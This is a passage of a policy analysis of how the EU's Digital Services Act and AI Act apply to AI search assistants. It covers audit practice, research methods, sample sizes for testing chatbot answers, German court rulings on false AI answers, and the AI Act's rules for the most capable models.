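The audit firms have given reasons for their caution. Under its agreement with Meta, EY gives no opinions on legal interpretation, so Meta defines ambiguous terms. In its YouTube report, EY gives no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms, because they may not work as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases. The firms also hold back where the Commission is investigating, since it may have evidence they have not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG recommended this in a position paper. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

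The complaint about missing standards is fair, because financial auditors can rely on rules developed over decades, while the DSA does not define terms such as "plain and intelligible language". The audit firm Forvis Mazars told the Commission that companies and auditors should share an understanding of the criteria by the second round. KPMG found that the firms' testing methods still varied in that round and that the duties on systemic risk needed more guidance.

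The other arguments are weaker. If an algorithm may not work as intended, that is a reason to test it. The Commission's detailed audit rules require tests of algorithms where an auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance, and Holznagel argues that outside research and open investigations should be enough to raise such doubts. He also finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip auditing a duty because it is under investigation. EY's Facebook audit skipped 14 provisions for that reason, including the main ones on systemic risk.

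X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, took a different approach. Its *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) lists machine learning specialists on the team. FTI gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating, and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on risk management. It objected that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it. However, Chapman reports that FTI lacked the resources to carry out its planned tests of X's recommender system.

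Only the Commission can punish the failures that auditors identify. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation and unclear law. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Pornhub kept FTI but has also resisted its findings. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the site again refused to check all its users' ages, and that FTI rated its protection of minors non-compliant for the second year in a row.

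If an audit of an AI assistant gave no assurance about algorithms, it would leave out nearly everything that matters. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for testing election answers without finding out whether ChatGPT leaves small parties out of them. The first audits also did little to settle when a new feature needs an assessment before launch. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do an assessment, but did not judge whether any particular launch had needed one. OpenAI updates ChatGPT often, so its auditor will have to make that judgement.

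### How outsiders test a recommender

Researchers outside the company have several ways to study what a service shows people.

Researchers can create automated accounts with chosen ages and habits and record what the service recommends. Because they know everything an account has done, they can spot false explanations, such as TikTok's references to comments that an account had never made. But a scripted account may behave unlike any real person. Solarova and colleagues warn that small choices, such as session length, can change the conclusion. They also found that some of TikTok's explanations had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper, so nobody could repeat the test in the same form.

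Users can instead share their own records, either by installing software that tracks what they see or by donating data they have downloaded. The Pew study of AI Overviews relied on such browsing records. These records show what real users clicked on, which automated accounts cannot do. But volunteers may differ from other users, and researchers can't control which pages the volunteers see.

Scraping, in which software collects pages automatically, produces large samples cheaply. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used it to compare the summaries' sources with ordinary search results. But scraping records only what a service shows the scraper, not how many people saw the same thing. Article 40(12) helps by giving researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, a right to publicly accessible data on very large services.

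The strongest evidence of cause and effect comes from experiments inside the service, in which the company randomly changes what some users see and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Google's published test of its warnings about child sexual abuse material shows how useful such results can be. Outsiders can also run experiments, as Agarwal and Sen did with AI Overviews, but these are usually too small to detect rare harms. Radsch contrasts the loss of clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured with a US antitrust ruling of September 2025, in which the judge declined, for lack of evidence, to let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI products.

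Article 40(4) gives independent researchers a way to analyse companies' large datasets. *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, an academic article, explains that a researcher sends a request to a national Digital Services Coordinator, who checks it and passes it to the service. This route opened on 29 October 2025, 20 months later than planned. KPMG found that no service had received such a request during the period covered by the 2025 audits, so auditors could check only whether the companies had procedures in place.

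### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes one of the first such requests. The group sent it to Germany's coordinator in the week the rules took effect, asking for Google's figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on the results page and read the AI Overview. In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access for this investigation.

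Google's figures could cover far more people than the outside studies of lost clicks, and could show whether news sites lose more than others. But simply comparing searches with and without a summary would have the same weakness as Pew's comparison, because Google shows summaries more often for certain kinds of question. If Google has ever withheld AI Overviews from a random group of European users, researchers should ask for those results. Comparing that group with users who did get the summaries would measure how the summaries affect news sites.

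Google claims that it does not show AI Overviews for news or political topics, but in September 2025 AlgorithmWatch easily got them by searching for questions about the German government. Several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, although he had left office that May. By late October, political searches produced fewer summaries. AlgorithmWatch thinks this may have been a response to a complaint that it and other organisations had made that month. These searches were too informal to measure how common the error about Scholz was, but an auditor who had tested only in October could have missed it.

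### Proposals for better audits

Researchers have proposed several ways to make audits of recommender systems more demanding.

| Proposal | What auditors would do | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users (Solarova and colleagues) | Run accounts that imitate different people and compare what each one sees | Accounts that the service does not block or treat differently, and repeated tests through the year |
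| Risk scenarios (*Auditing Recommender Systems*) | Start from one specific harm and choose measurements that could detect it | Agreement on the scenarios, and data from inside the company |
| Shared definitions and evidence (Chapman) | Use common meanings for key terms, and check companies' own data and user tests | Guidance from the Commission, and a minimum standard for evidence |
| Full coverage (Holznagel) | Interpret the law themselves and audit every duty, including those under investigation | Firms willing to risk being contradicted by the Commission |

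Auditing with simulated users addresses the failures described above most directly, because it measures what the system does. Solarova and colleagues illustrate the method with the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. An auditor could create accounts for a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old with the same interests, and check whether those interests affect the advertisements shown to the 15-year-old. This would also test a company's claim that it can recognise minors. In the first audits, Meta's auditor relied on the ages that users had stated.

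*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) helps auditors decide what to test. Its method has four steps: plan the audit, define scenarios, develop measurements and evaluate the results. A scenario might be that an assistant leaves a small party out of answers about fuel tax shortly before an election. That is specific enough to test, whereas "negative effects on civic discourse" is not. The drawback is that auditors find only problems that somebody thought of in advance.

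Chapman's proposal would do the most to make services comparable, and it could start soonest, since companies already hold much of the data. It would also need the least help from the Commission if companies and auditors agreed on definitions themselves, though companies would probably prefer ones that are easy to meet.

None of these methods removes the conflict of interest that arises when a service chooses and pays its own auditor. Solarova and colleagues mention alternatives, including mandatory rotation of firms, publicly funded auditors and "adversarial" audits that don't depend on the company's cooperation. Mandatory rotation by itself would have helped X, which already wanted a new firm. It would be better if the Commission chose the auditor and the service paid, but that would require changing Article 37.

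### What changes when the service writes an answer

An outsider can audit a search engine by saving a ranked list of results and comparing it with another list. AI answers don't come as ranked lists, and Olaizola Rosenblat points out that it is harder to tell from a written answer which information the system prioritised. The tester has to break the answer into parts: which parties it names, in what order, what position it gives each, and which sources it links to.

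The answer also depends on how the user words the question. A voter might ask "Which parties want to cut fuel tax?" or "who will make petrol cheaper", or might wrongly assume that a certain party plans to double the tax and ask why. An assistant that answers the neutral question correctly may still accept the false assumption. A fair test therefore needs several wordings of each question, including some that contain mistakes real people make.

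Memory can also make results vary, because it can change what ChatGPT searches for. A tester can compare a new account that has memory switched off with an account that has a planned history. Audits should test the product that voters use. The developer interfaces through which companies also sell access to their models are easier to test, but Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's was a poor guide to the pages ChatGPT cites.

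The rest of the variation comes from chance. When Chen and Koudas repeated a question on the same day, most of the cited pages changed. A correct answer to one voter therefore does not show that the next voter will also get a correct answer.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested assistants in ways that avoid some of these problems. The Dutch data protection authority asked chatbots for voting advice and counted which parties came first. The same two parties dominated, which is evidence of bias whatever the right advice would have been. In Latvia, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recorded the sources of the answers, so they could compare languages without judging every sentence. On health, the study *Does the Citation Matter?* compared the sources of AI Overviews with ordinary search results. Checking sources takes less work than checking accuracy, but an answer can cite a hospital and still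 misquote it.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose that a tester wants to know how often an assistant gives wrong answers about an election. To estimate a share *p* with a margin of error *m* at the usual 95% level, the tester needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

independent answers. If the error rate is 30% and the margin is three percentage points, this comes to 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0009, or about 900 answers.

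Repeated answers to the same question are not independent. An assistant that has learned the wrong election date will probably give it again. If the tester asks each question *k* times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of answers needed rises to

*n* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*).

A correlation of 0 means that a mistake on one attempt doesn't help predict the next, and a correlation of 1 means that the assistant gets a given question right every time or wrong every time. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.4, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.4, or 4.6. The tester needs about 4,100 answers, ten to each of some 410 questions.

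| Repeats of each question | Questions needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 470 | 2,330 |
| 10 | 410 | 4,100 |

Repeating questions is an inefficient way to estimate the overall error rate, and an audit would still need at least about 360 different questions no matter how many times it repeated each one. Repetition saves work only if writing a question and its answer key takes much more effort than collecting and checking an answer.

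Auditors also need to repeat questions to find out whether an assistant makes the same errors each time. A 30% error rate could mean that the assistant always gets the same 30% of questions wrong, or that it gets every question wrong 30% of the time. In the first case, a voter who asks again gets the same false answer, and the company needs to correct particular facts. In the second, asking again may help, and the company needs to make the assistant more consistent.

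Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts. By the same formula, with a correlation of 0.4, repeating those prompts any number of times would be equivalent to at most about 33 independent answers from each chatbot, too few to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. Greene and Shapiro collected nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions from five models, or about three answers per question from each model. Even if only half of the questions came from propaganda, the margin of error for one model would be about 1.3 percentage points, assuming the same correlation and an error rate of 30%.

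The tester could ask each question in five wordings on each of two accounts, one with memory and one without, instead of repeating it identically ten times. Comparing the about 2,050 answers from each kind of account would show whether memory makes answers worse. The tester would still need to repeat some questions word for word to separate the effect of wording from chance.

Checking the answers would cost more than collecting them. The EU has 24 official languages, so a separate estimate for each would take about 98,000 answers per assistant. Checking these by hand, at three minutes each, would take about 4,900 hours. An auditor would probably use software for most of this. If the software catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones, an assistant with a true error rate of 10% would appear to have a rate of 13.5%. The auditor can correct for this by checking a random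 sample by hand, as long as the sample covers every language.

### One question bank for all three channels

A regulator under a joint regime might want to put the same questions to TikTok, Google Search and ChatGPT. The set could contain 410 questions with answers that anyone can check, such as the voting date, the documents a voter needs and each party's published position on fuel tax. Ideally, the questions would be a random sample of what people ask. The companies have this data, and researchers could request it under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act. If the tester invents the questions, the results apply only to those questions.

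A tester can enter the questions directly into search engines and assistants. Because a feed doesn't take questions, the tester would have to run accounts with different ages, locations and interests for two weeks, record every post shown to them and look for posts that bear on any of the questions.

| What the tester records | Feed | Search results | AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct information | At least one post gives it | At least one result on the first page gives it | The answer states it |
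| False information | At least one post contains it | At least one result contains it | The answer states it |
| No information | No relevant post | No relevant result | A refusal or an evasive answer |
| Source | The account that posted it | The publisher of the page | A link or a named source, if there is one |

The shared questions would be most useful for finding the cause of a problem. If feeds, search results and AI answers all omit a small party's fuel-tax policy, perhaps no newspaper has reported it, in which case changing one product will not help much. If Google's first page includes the party's manifesto but ChatGPT leaves the party out, the cause is probably how ChatGPT chooses its sources or writes its answers.

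The shared questions would not allow a fair ranking of the services, though. Suppose the assistant answers 123 of the 410 questions wrongly, an error rate of 30%, while the posts in a feed over two weeks touch on only 20 of the questions and spread false claims about six. That is 30% of the questions the posts touched on, but about 1.5% of all 410. Neither figure is comparable to the assistant's error rate, because the posts did not address the other 390 questions.

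Search results cause the opposite problem. If each of ten results has an independent 5% chance of containing a false claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. By this measure, an assistant that gives a false answer 5% of the time would look eight times safer. But someone using the search engine may open only one page, or may notice that other results contradict the false claim.

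The sample sizes differ too. One account's feed reflects a single history, so checking it for claims about 410 questions does not give the tester 410 independent observations. To estimate how often feeds show false claims, the tester would need hundreds of accounts, and these would still only be imitations of voters' accounts.

The audit also can't show which channel misleads more people. That depends on how many people see a false claim, whether they believe it and whether they check it. Someone who asks ChatGPT about fuel tax wants an answer and may act on it, while someone who scrolls past a false video may forget it within minutes. A bank of single questions can't capture a long conversation in which the assistant gradually steers a voter towards one party. To measure these effects, researchers would need experiments that compare what participants know and how they intend to vote after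 using each channel.

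## Illegal content and liability when the service writes the text

An audit can show how often an assistant gives false answers, but it does little for a person falsely described as a criminal in one of them. That person needs the DSA's rules on illegal content, which lawmakers wrote with users' posts in mind.

### How the rules work for users' posts

Under Article 16, every hosting service must let anyone report content they consider illegal. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location (usually a web address) and include the sender's name and email address. The service must confirm receipt, make a timely and careful decision and tell the sender the result. The DSA sets no deadline in days or hours. A service that removes a post must tell the author why, and on a platform both the author and the person who reported the post can appeal.

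Trusted flaggers send the same kind of notices, but Article 22 requires platforms to deal with their notices first. A national coordinator grants the status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms and report accurately. The platform still decides whether to remove the post.

Under Article 6, hosting protection lasts until a service knows that a user's content is illegal and fails to remove it quickly. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The protection mainly spares the service from paying damages or penalties, and courts can still order a protected service to stop or prevent an infringement. The author of the post gets no protection, so in principle the victim always has someone to hold responsible.

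### The gap for search engines

The DSA does not specify which liability protection, if any, a search engine has. Lawmakers dropped the Council's plan to treat search engines like caching services, and Lorente and Gardhouse note that scholars already disagreed about this under the DSA's predecessor, the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Caching protection would not have suited AI summaries, because a caching service must not modify the information it copies.

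Hosting protection also fits poorly. It covers information that a "recipient of the service" provides, and a newspaper does not give Google its articles to store. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 excludes the owners of indexed websites from the recipients of Bing's service. The report relies on Recital 77, which is about counting users and doesn't settle who counts as a recipient for hosting protection.

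Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine need not check pages before listing them, because it usually has no contact with their authors and a general duty to check could threaten its existence. A regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) summarises the rule as meaning that a search engine has to act only after it receives specific notice of an obvious violation that it can recognise at first sight.

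The gap also affects duties. Article 16 requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, but it is unclear whether this covers OpenAI as the provider of a search engine. Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, and OpenAI probably doesn't have to do this. The Commission could make up for some of this through Article 35, whose list of possible safeguards includes faster handling of notices and cooperation with trusted flaggers.

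### Text that no user supplied

Bassini and Palumbo point out on Verfassungsblog that someone who asks an assistant a question supplies only the prompt. If the assistant falsely tells a voter that a candidate has a fraud conviction, the voter did not write the claim and has done nothing wrong, so there is no user to receive the reasons for its removal, appeal against the decision or pay damages.

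AI answers also leave no fixed item to take down. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, noted that Google's AI features write new text for every query, so nobody can reliably reproduce an answer. The candidate has no web address to put in a notice, and the company can't delete an answer its model hasn't written yet. The company can filter the accusation out of new answers, stop using a misleading source or retrain the model. It could also refuse all questions that mention the candidate's name, but that would hide true information about the candidate and anyone else with the same name.

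Checking that the repair worked also takes effort. One look shows whether a post has been removed, but an assistant may repeat an accusation in only some of its answers. If the accusation appears in 2% of answers about the candidate, a tester who asks 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing it. The tester would need about 150 answers without the accusation to be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 2% of them.

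Trusted flaggers can search public posts but can't see private conversations, so they could test prompts in their own field and report those that produce illegal answers. A reporting form for an assistant should therefore accept the prompt, a copy of the answer and the date instead of a web address.

### Bing's position on content moderation

In its 2026 report, Microsoft again argued that Bing's search and AI features do not generally conduct "content moderation", which the DSA defines as action against illegal or rule-breaking information that users provide. Microsoft says that classifiers instead check each prompt, and that Bing may respond to a flagged prompt by changing the subject, showing ordinary search results or generating no answer. It says it tracks how often these filters block too much or too little, but it publishes no figures.

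The argument is strong for answers but weaker for prompts, which users do provide. Microsoft also penalizes users who break its rules. Its *EU Digital Services Act Very Large Online Search Engine, Bing Transparency Report* (2025) counts 8,253 account restrictions in Bing's image generator over six months. This is ordinary user moderation, and the word "generally" leaves room for it.

Microsoft's argument also has a drawback for the company, because hosting protection can't cover Bing's answers if they are neither information from users nor content that Bing hosts. An AI company can't consistently claim that an answer is its users' content when someone sues and its own content when a regulator asks about moderation.

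### German courts on false AI answers

At least five German regional courts ruled on AI answers between September 2025 and September 2026. All five cases were applications for interim injunctions, which are quick, provisional orders, so none of the courts had to decide on damages.

In August 2025, Grok claimed in a reply on X that Campact, a German campaign organisation, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied this, and LG Hamburg (2025) banned the claim, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court held that the operator of Grok's account had adopted the statement by presenting it there. It did not accept that users would take the claim less seriously because an AI wrote it, since Grok describes its statements as fact-based. The ruling is a weak precedent because the operator offered no evidence that the claim was true and the court gave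 very short reasons. The case was also unusually simple for an AI answer because Grok's reply was a public post with a fixed address.

A group of plastic surgeons had less success in Frankfurt in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, the court found that an AI Overview about penis enlargement was "ultimately not false" when read in full. But the judges thought a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, given Google's dominance in search. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that companies could therefore use antitrust law against false AI texts. Antitrust law wouldn't help the candidate, whose complaint isn't about competition.

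The court in the Munich case gave the fullest reasoning. In January 2026, a publisher found that Google's autocomplete suggested searching for its name together with the German word for "scam", and that this search produced an AI Overview beginning with "Yes". The overview accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and linked it to other, dubious companies. None of the cited pages made that link. The publisher complained by letter and email on 2 February, and Google directed it to an online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information.

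Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that the publisher had not shown an obvious violation, because Google couldn't know whether the companies were connected. LG München I rejected these arguments in May. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the AI had evaluated the sources in its own words and added claims they did not contain. Article 6 therefore did not protect Google. The court was not persuaded by the argument that users could check the links, and compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which must be accurate even for people who don't read the article inside.

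The court also identified the problem with applying the 2018 rule to AI text. If Google had to correct only obvious errors, the publisher might have no remedy against anyone, because it couldn't sue the cited websites for a claim they had never made. The judges thought Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but they refused to limit that duty to obvious errors because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting their authors. Richard Connor of the German broadcaster DW reported that Google would appeal.

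Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II took nearly the opposite view of the same technology. A perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands when listing cheap imitations. The court dismissed the application, finding that users understand such texts as a new format for search results and that Google does not steer their content. The rulings differ partly because a trade mark claim depends on whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The company had also made clear that it was not complaining about Google's failure to act after a notice.

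The Berlin judges found that Google does not influence which sources its AI uses, while the Munich judges stressed that only Google can influence the algorithms. The Munich view fits the evidence better, since Google's software selects the sources for both AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, and those sources are largely different.

A court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling in September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that AI Mode told people a doctor had been suspended from his post and convicted of a crime, when both facts concerned another former professor. Google refused to act when the doctor complained and did nothing after a lawyer's letter. The court banned three versions of the text, reasoning that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is a poor test, because a chatbot may accept a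 false correction as readily as a true one. Checking the answer against its sources, as the Munich court suggested, would be more reliable.

In both cases Google lost, it had received complaints before the court ruled. It is therefore still unsettled whether a company must pay for harm a false AI answer causes before anyone complains.

### Whether the search-engine label mattered

The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have shielded OpenAI from liability. The wording of Article 6 gives this argument little support, because the protection depends on storing information that a user provided, whatever the service is called. Meta is fully responsible for its own announcements on Facebook, even though Facebook is a platform. Likewise, a platform label would not have protected OpenAI from liability for sentences that its model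 wrote.

The search-engine label doesn't clearly rule out protection either. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are hosting services, OpenAI could claim protection for the prompts and files that users store in ChatGPT. Çetin and colleagues left open whether the label would also affect OpenAI's responsibility for ChatGPT's answers. The Munich ruling suggests it would not, since the court held Google responsible for its AI's text even though Google Search is a designated search engine.

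The label affects procedure more than liability. If the Commission had labelled ChatGPT a platform, the service would clearly have needed a reporting form, an appeals system and priority handling for reports from trusted flaggers. By labelling it only a search engine, the Commission avoided sending a misleading signal about liability but left people whom ChatGPT defames with a less certain way to complain.

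### Protection in exchange for duties

Bassini and Palumbo propose on Verfassungsblog that AI companies should receive hosting protection in return for binding duties to manage risk. They consider strict liability too harsh for text from a "black box" and think lighter rules would help Europe compete. Their proposal would also give victims a complaints procedure much cheaper than going to court. A company that faced damages for every mistake might refuse to answer questions about real people, including politicians.

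Those who consider an AI company a content provider reply that it chose to build the system and earns money from its answers. The Munich court's point about the missing author is a stronger reason to hold the company responsible. When Facebook is not liable for a post, the victim can still sue the person who wrote it. If OpenAI had the same protection, the victim might be unable to claim compensation from anyone for harm done before the first complaint.

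The exchange has also become less attractive since Bassini and Palumbo proposed it in April 2026. OpenAI will have to meet the risk duties from January 2027 anyway because ChatGPT has been designated, so lawmakers would get nothing in return for giving it protection. The exchange still makes sense for smaller companies if they agree to accept notices and deal with them quickly.

A better compromise would let victims obtain an injunction against any AI company, but make damages depend on how the company behaved. A company would owe damages if it ignored a well-supported complaint or published an accusation of a crime that its cited sources did not support. Companies can automatically check an answer against its cited sources before showing it, although such checks would miss some errors and delay some correct answers.

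### One false accusation in three places

Suppose a small party's candidate shares a name with a man convicted of fraud. Two weeks before the election, a Facebook user posts that the candidate is the fraudster. A local blog makes the same claim, and Google shows it in the extract below the blog's link. When someone asks an AI assistant who is standing, its answer combines the candidate's biography with an accurate news report about the other man. The table shows what would probably happen in Germany if other courts follow the Munich ruling.

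| | Facebook post | Search extract | AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible from the start? | The user who posted it | The blogger | The AI company, though damages are unsettled |
| What should the candidate send? | The post's address and proof of a clean record | The search terms, the page's address and the same proof | The prompt, a dated screenshot and the same proof |
| When must the service act? | Quickly, once the notice makes the illegality clear | Once the notice shows an obvious violation | At the latest after a specific complaint, even if the error is not obvious |
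| What must it do? | Remove the post | Remove the extract or the result | Check the claim and stop the assistant repeating it |
| What could remain? | Copies that other users posted | The blog page itself | The same claim in other wordings or other assistants |

The proof matters most for the post and the extract. If the candidate writes only "this is a lie", Facebook and Google may be unable to tell who is right, and can reasonably leave the claim up. An official certificate showing no convictions makes the error clear. If the assistant cited the news report, the AI company should be able to find its mistake without the certificate, because the report describes a different man. If the assistant answered from memory, the company has no source to check and has to rely on what the candidate sends.

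A candidate would find it hard to get a court order before the vote. The doctor in Aachen got the injunction on 24 September, 27 days after first complaining, and the publisher in Munich waited almost four months from its first letter. But the Aachen court ruled nine days after the lawyer's letter, so a candidate who hired a lawyer immediately might get an order just before the vote. The order would bind only the company that the candidate had taken to court.

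The candidate could have the Facebook post and the blog page removed and still face the same accusation from every assistant that confuses the two men. The biography and the news report are both accurate, so no website would need correcting. The candidate would have to complain to each AI company separately, and might never learn which assistants had repeated the claim to voters. A company that counted such complaints could see whether its assistant regularly confuses people who share a name, and include the problem in its yearly risk assessment.

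## The AI Act and the case for separate rules

A language model that confuses two people with the same name can repeat the mistake in every product that runs on it. Correcting the model once would help the users of all those products, whereas the DSA's strictest duties reach only the services the Commission has designated. This is the basic reason to regulate models separately, as the AI Act already does for the most capable ones.

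### Which models the strictest AI rules cover

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also manage the dangers those models create.

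A model belongs to the higher level if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this when training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would pass the threshold after about twelve days of uninterrupted work.

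This threshold does not depend on how many people use the model, but the Commission can also designate models below it. Çetin and colleagues note that one factor in that decision is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users or a large number of end users. A provider can ask the Commission not to classify a model that meets the criteria.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) that a computing threshold can miss smaller models on which important institutions depend, and catch large models that few people use. They also criticise the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires that a risk have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread into the products that use the model, and be "specific" to high-impact capabilities.

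The word "specific" is the main obstacle to covering false answers. Hacker and colleagues cite a study of systematic reviews, which summarise existing research, in which the hallucination rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the newer GPT-4. If older models make more mistakes, mistakes are hardly specific to the most advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues therefore see only a "narrow road" to covering hallucinations, for instance by arguing that advanced models make false claims sound more convincing.

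Hacker and colleagues make a better argument in the same paper when they conclude that large-scale discrimination does qualify, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. The same reasoning should apply to false answers. If a million people each ask an old model one question and it is wrong 40% of the time, 400,000 get a false answer, compared with 2.9 million if ten million people each ask a newer model one question and it is wrong 29% of the time.

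### Misinformation and manipulation in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these obligations.

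Signing the Code is voluntary. Hacker and colleagues write that companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act this summer, and its preamble states that codes grant no such presumption. Companies can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

The Code lists four risks that providers must always consider:

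- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Misinformation is not on this list. As Çetin and colleagues point out, the Code mentions a model's tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure its sources only as characteristics that can contribute to a risk. Harmful manipulation is the listed risk closest to the fuel-tax voter's problem. A provider would have to consider whether a campaign could use its model to write thousands of personal messages that mislead drivers about a rival party. It is much less clear that the provider would have to consider an assistant that gets the party's policy wrong or leaves a small party out, because nobody is manipulating the voter.

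Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A conscientious company could include election errors among these risks. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will do so consistently, because the Code concentrates on the four listed risks.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Model providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office, the department responsible for the AI Act, gained full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes them. The office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrections (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also make a provider withdraw a model from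 the market.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model before its release, and the maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion, half the limit under the DSA.

Yicai's report also describes three new ways to complain. Members of the public can report AI products that the office supervises, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with AI companies can report violations in confidence.

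### The two laws side by side

| | AI Act: most capable models | DSA: very large services |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model, whatever product uses it | A service, whatever technology it uses |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations in training, or a Commission decision | 45 million monthly EU users and a Commission decision |
| Timing | Before release and throughout the model's life | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact |
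| Protected interests | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, if the risk is specific to advanced models and affects the EU market | Legality of content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, health, minors and well-being |
| How the risk spreads | From the model into products that use it | Among the users of a service |
| Outside check | Evaluation by the Commission | Yearly audit by a firm that the service pays |
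| Publication | Summary of training content, but no duty to publish the risk assessment | Risk assessment, audit report and transparency reports |
| Researcher access | No general right | Public data, and non-public data for vetted researchers |

The differences in timing and openness matter most for the voter. A company can test a model thoroughly in March and still not know which websites the assistant will find in October, when someone publishes a false story a week before the election. The AI Act requires attention after release too, but an analysis of 1,178 safety papers, cited by Çetin and colleagues, found that company research concentrated on risks before release and neglected harms in real use, including misinformation.

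If the company finds that its model misstates small parties' policies, voters may never learn of it. Çetin and colleagues note that under the AI Act, requests for information depend mainly on the Commission and its scientific panel. Under the DSA, outsiders at least get a published assessment they can criticise.

### Recitals 118 and 119

Two recitals in the AI Act's preamble connect it to the DSA. Recital 119 allows an AI product, such as a chatbot, to be a search engine under the DSA to the extent that it searches the web. Recital 118 limits duplicate duties for companies. When a model is part of a designated service, the DSA's risk management already covers it, so the matching duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

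If Google assesses how AI Overviews affect an election, Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests that it should not have to repeat that work for the underlying model. But the DSA has no category for the risk of a model escaping human control, so Google would still have to examine that risk under the AI Act.

The presumption is harder to apply when one company makes the model and another runs the service. Microsoft assesses Bing, but OpenAI trained the model behind Copilot and sells it to many other companies. It would not make sense to excuse OpenAI from testing what the model does in other services because Microsoft has assessed Bing.

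ChatGPT could expose a different weakness. If the designation covers only its search function, the DSA assessment may include little about conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search. The presumption should not apply to those conversations, but the AI Act assessment may also include little about them because the Act focuses on the four listed risks. A long conversation that worsens someone's depression could therefore receive little attention under either law.

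Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if companies study the model and the service together. Bassini and Palumbo add on Verfassungsblog that the two recitals coordinate risk management but do not settle how the DSA's rules on content moderation should apply to AI.

### Who supervises AI inside a very large service

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office supervision of AI products inside very large services. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new powers took effect on 2 August.

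Under the amended Article 75, only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act against a product that is, or forms part of, a designated platform or search engine. The same applies, with exceptions for areas such as banking and policing, when a company builds a product on its own model. ChatGPT now meets both conditions. The Gemini app and Claude, which run on their companies' own models, meet only the second. If Perplexity offers an assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, a national authority is responsible, and many of those authorities are not ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to Yicai.

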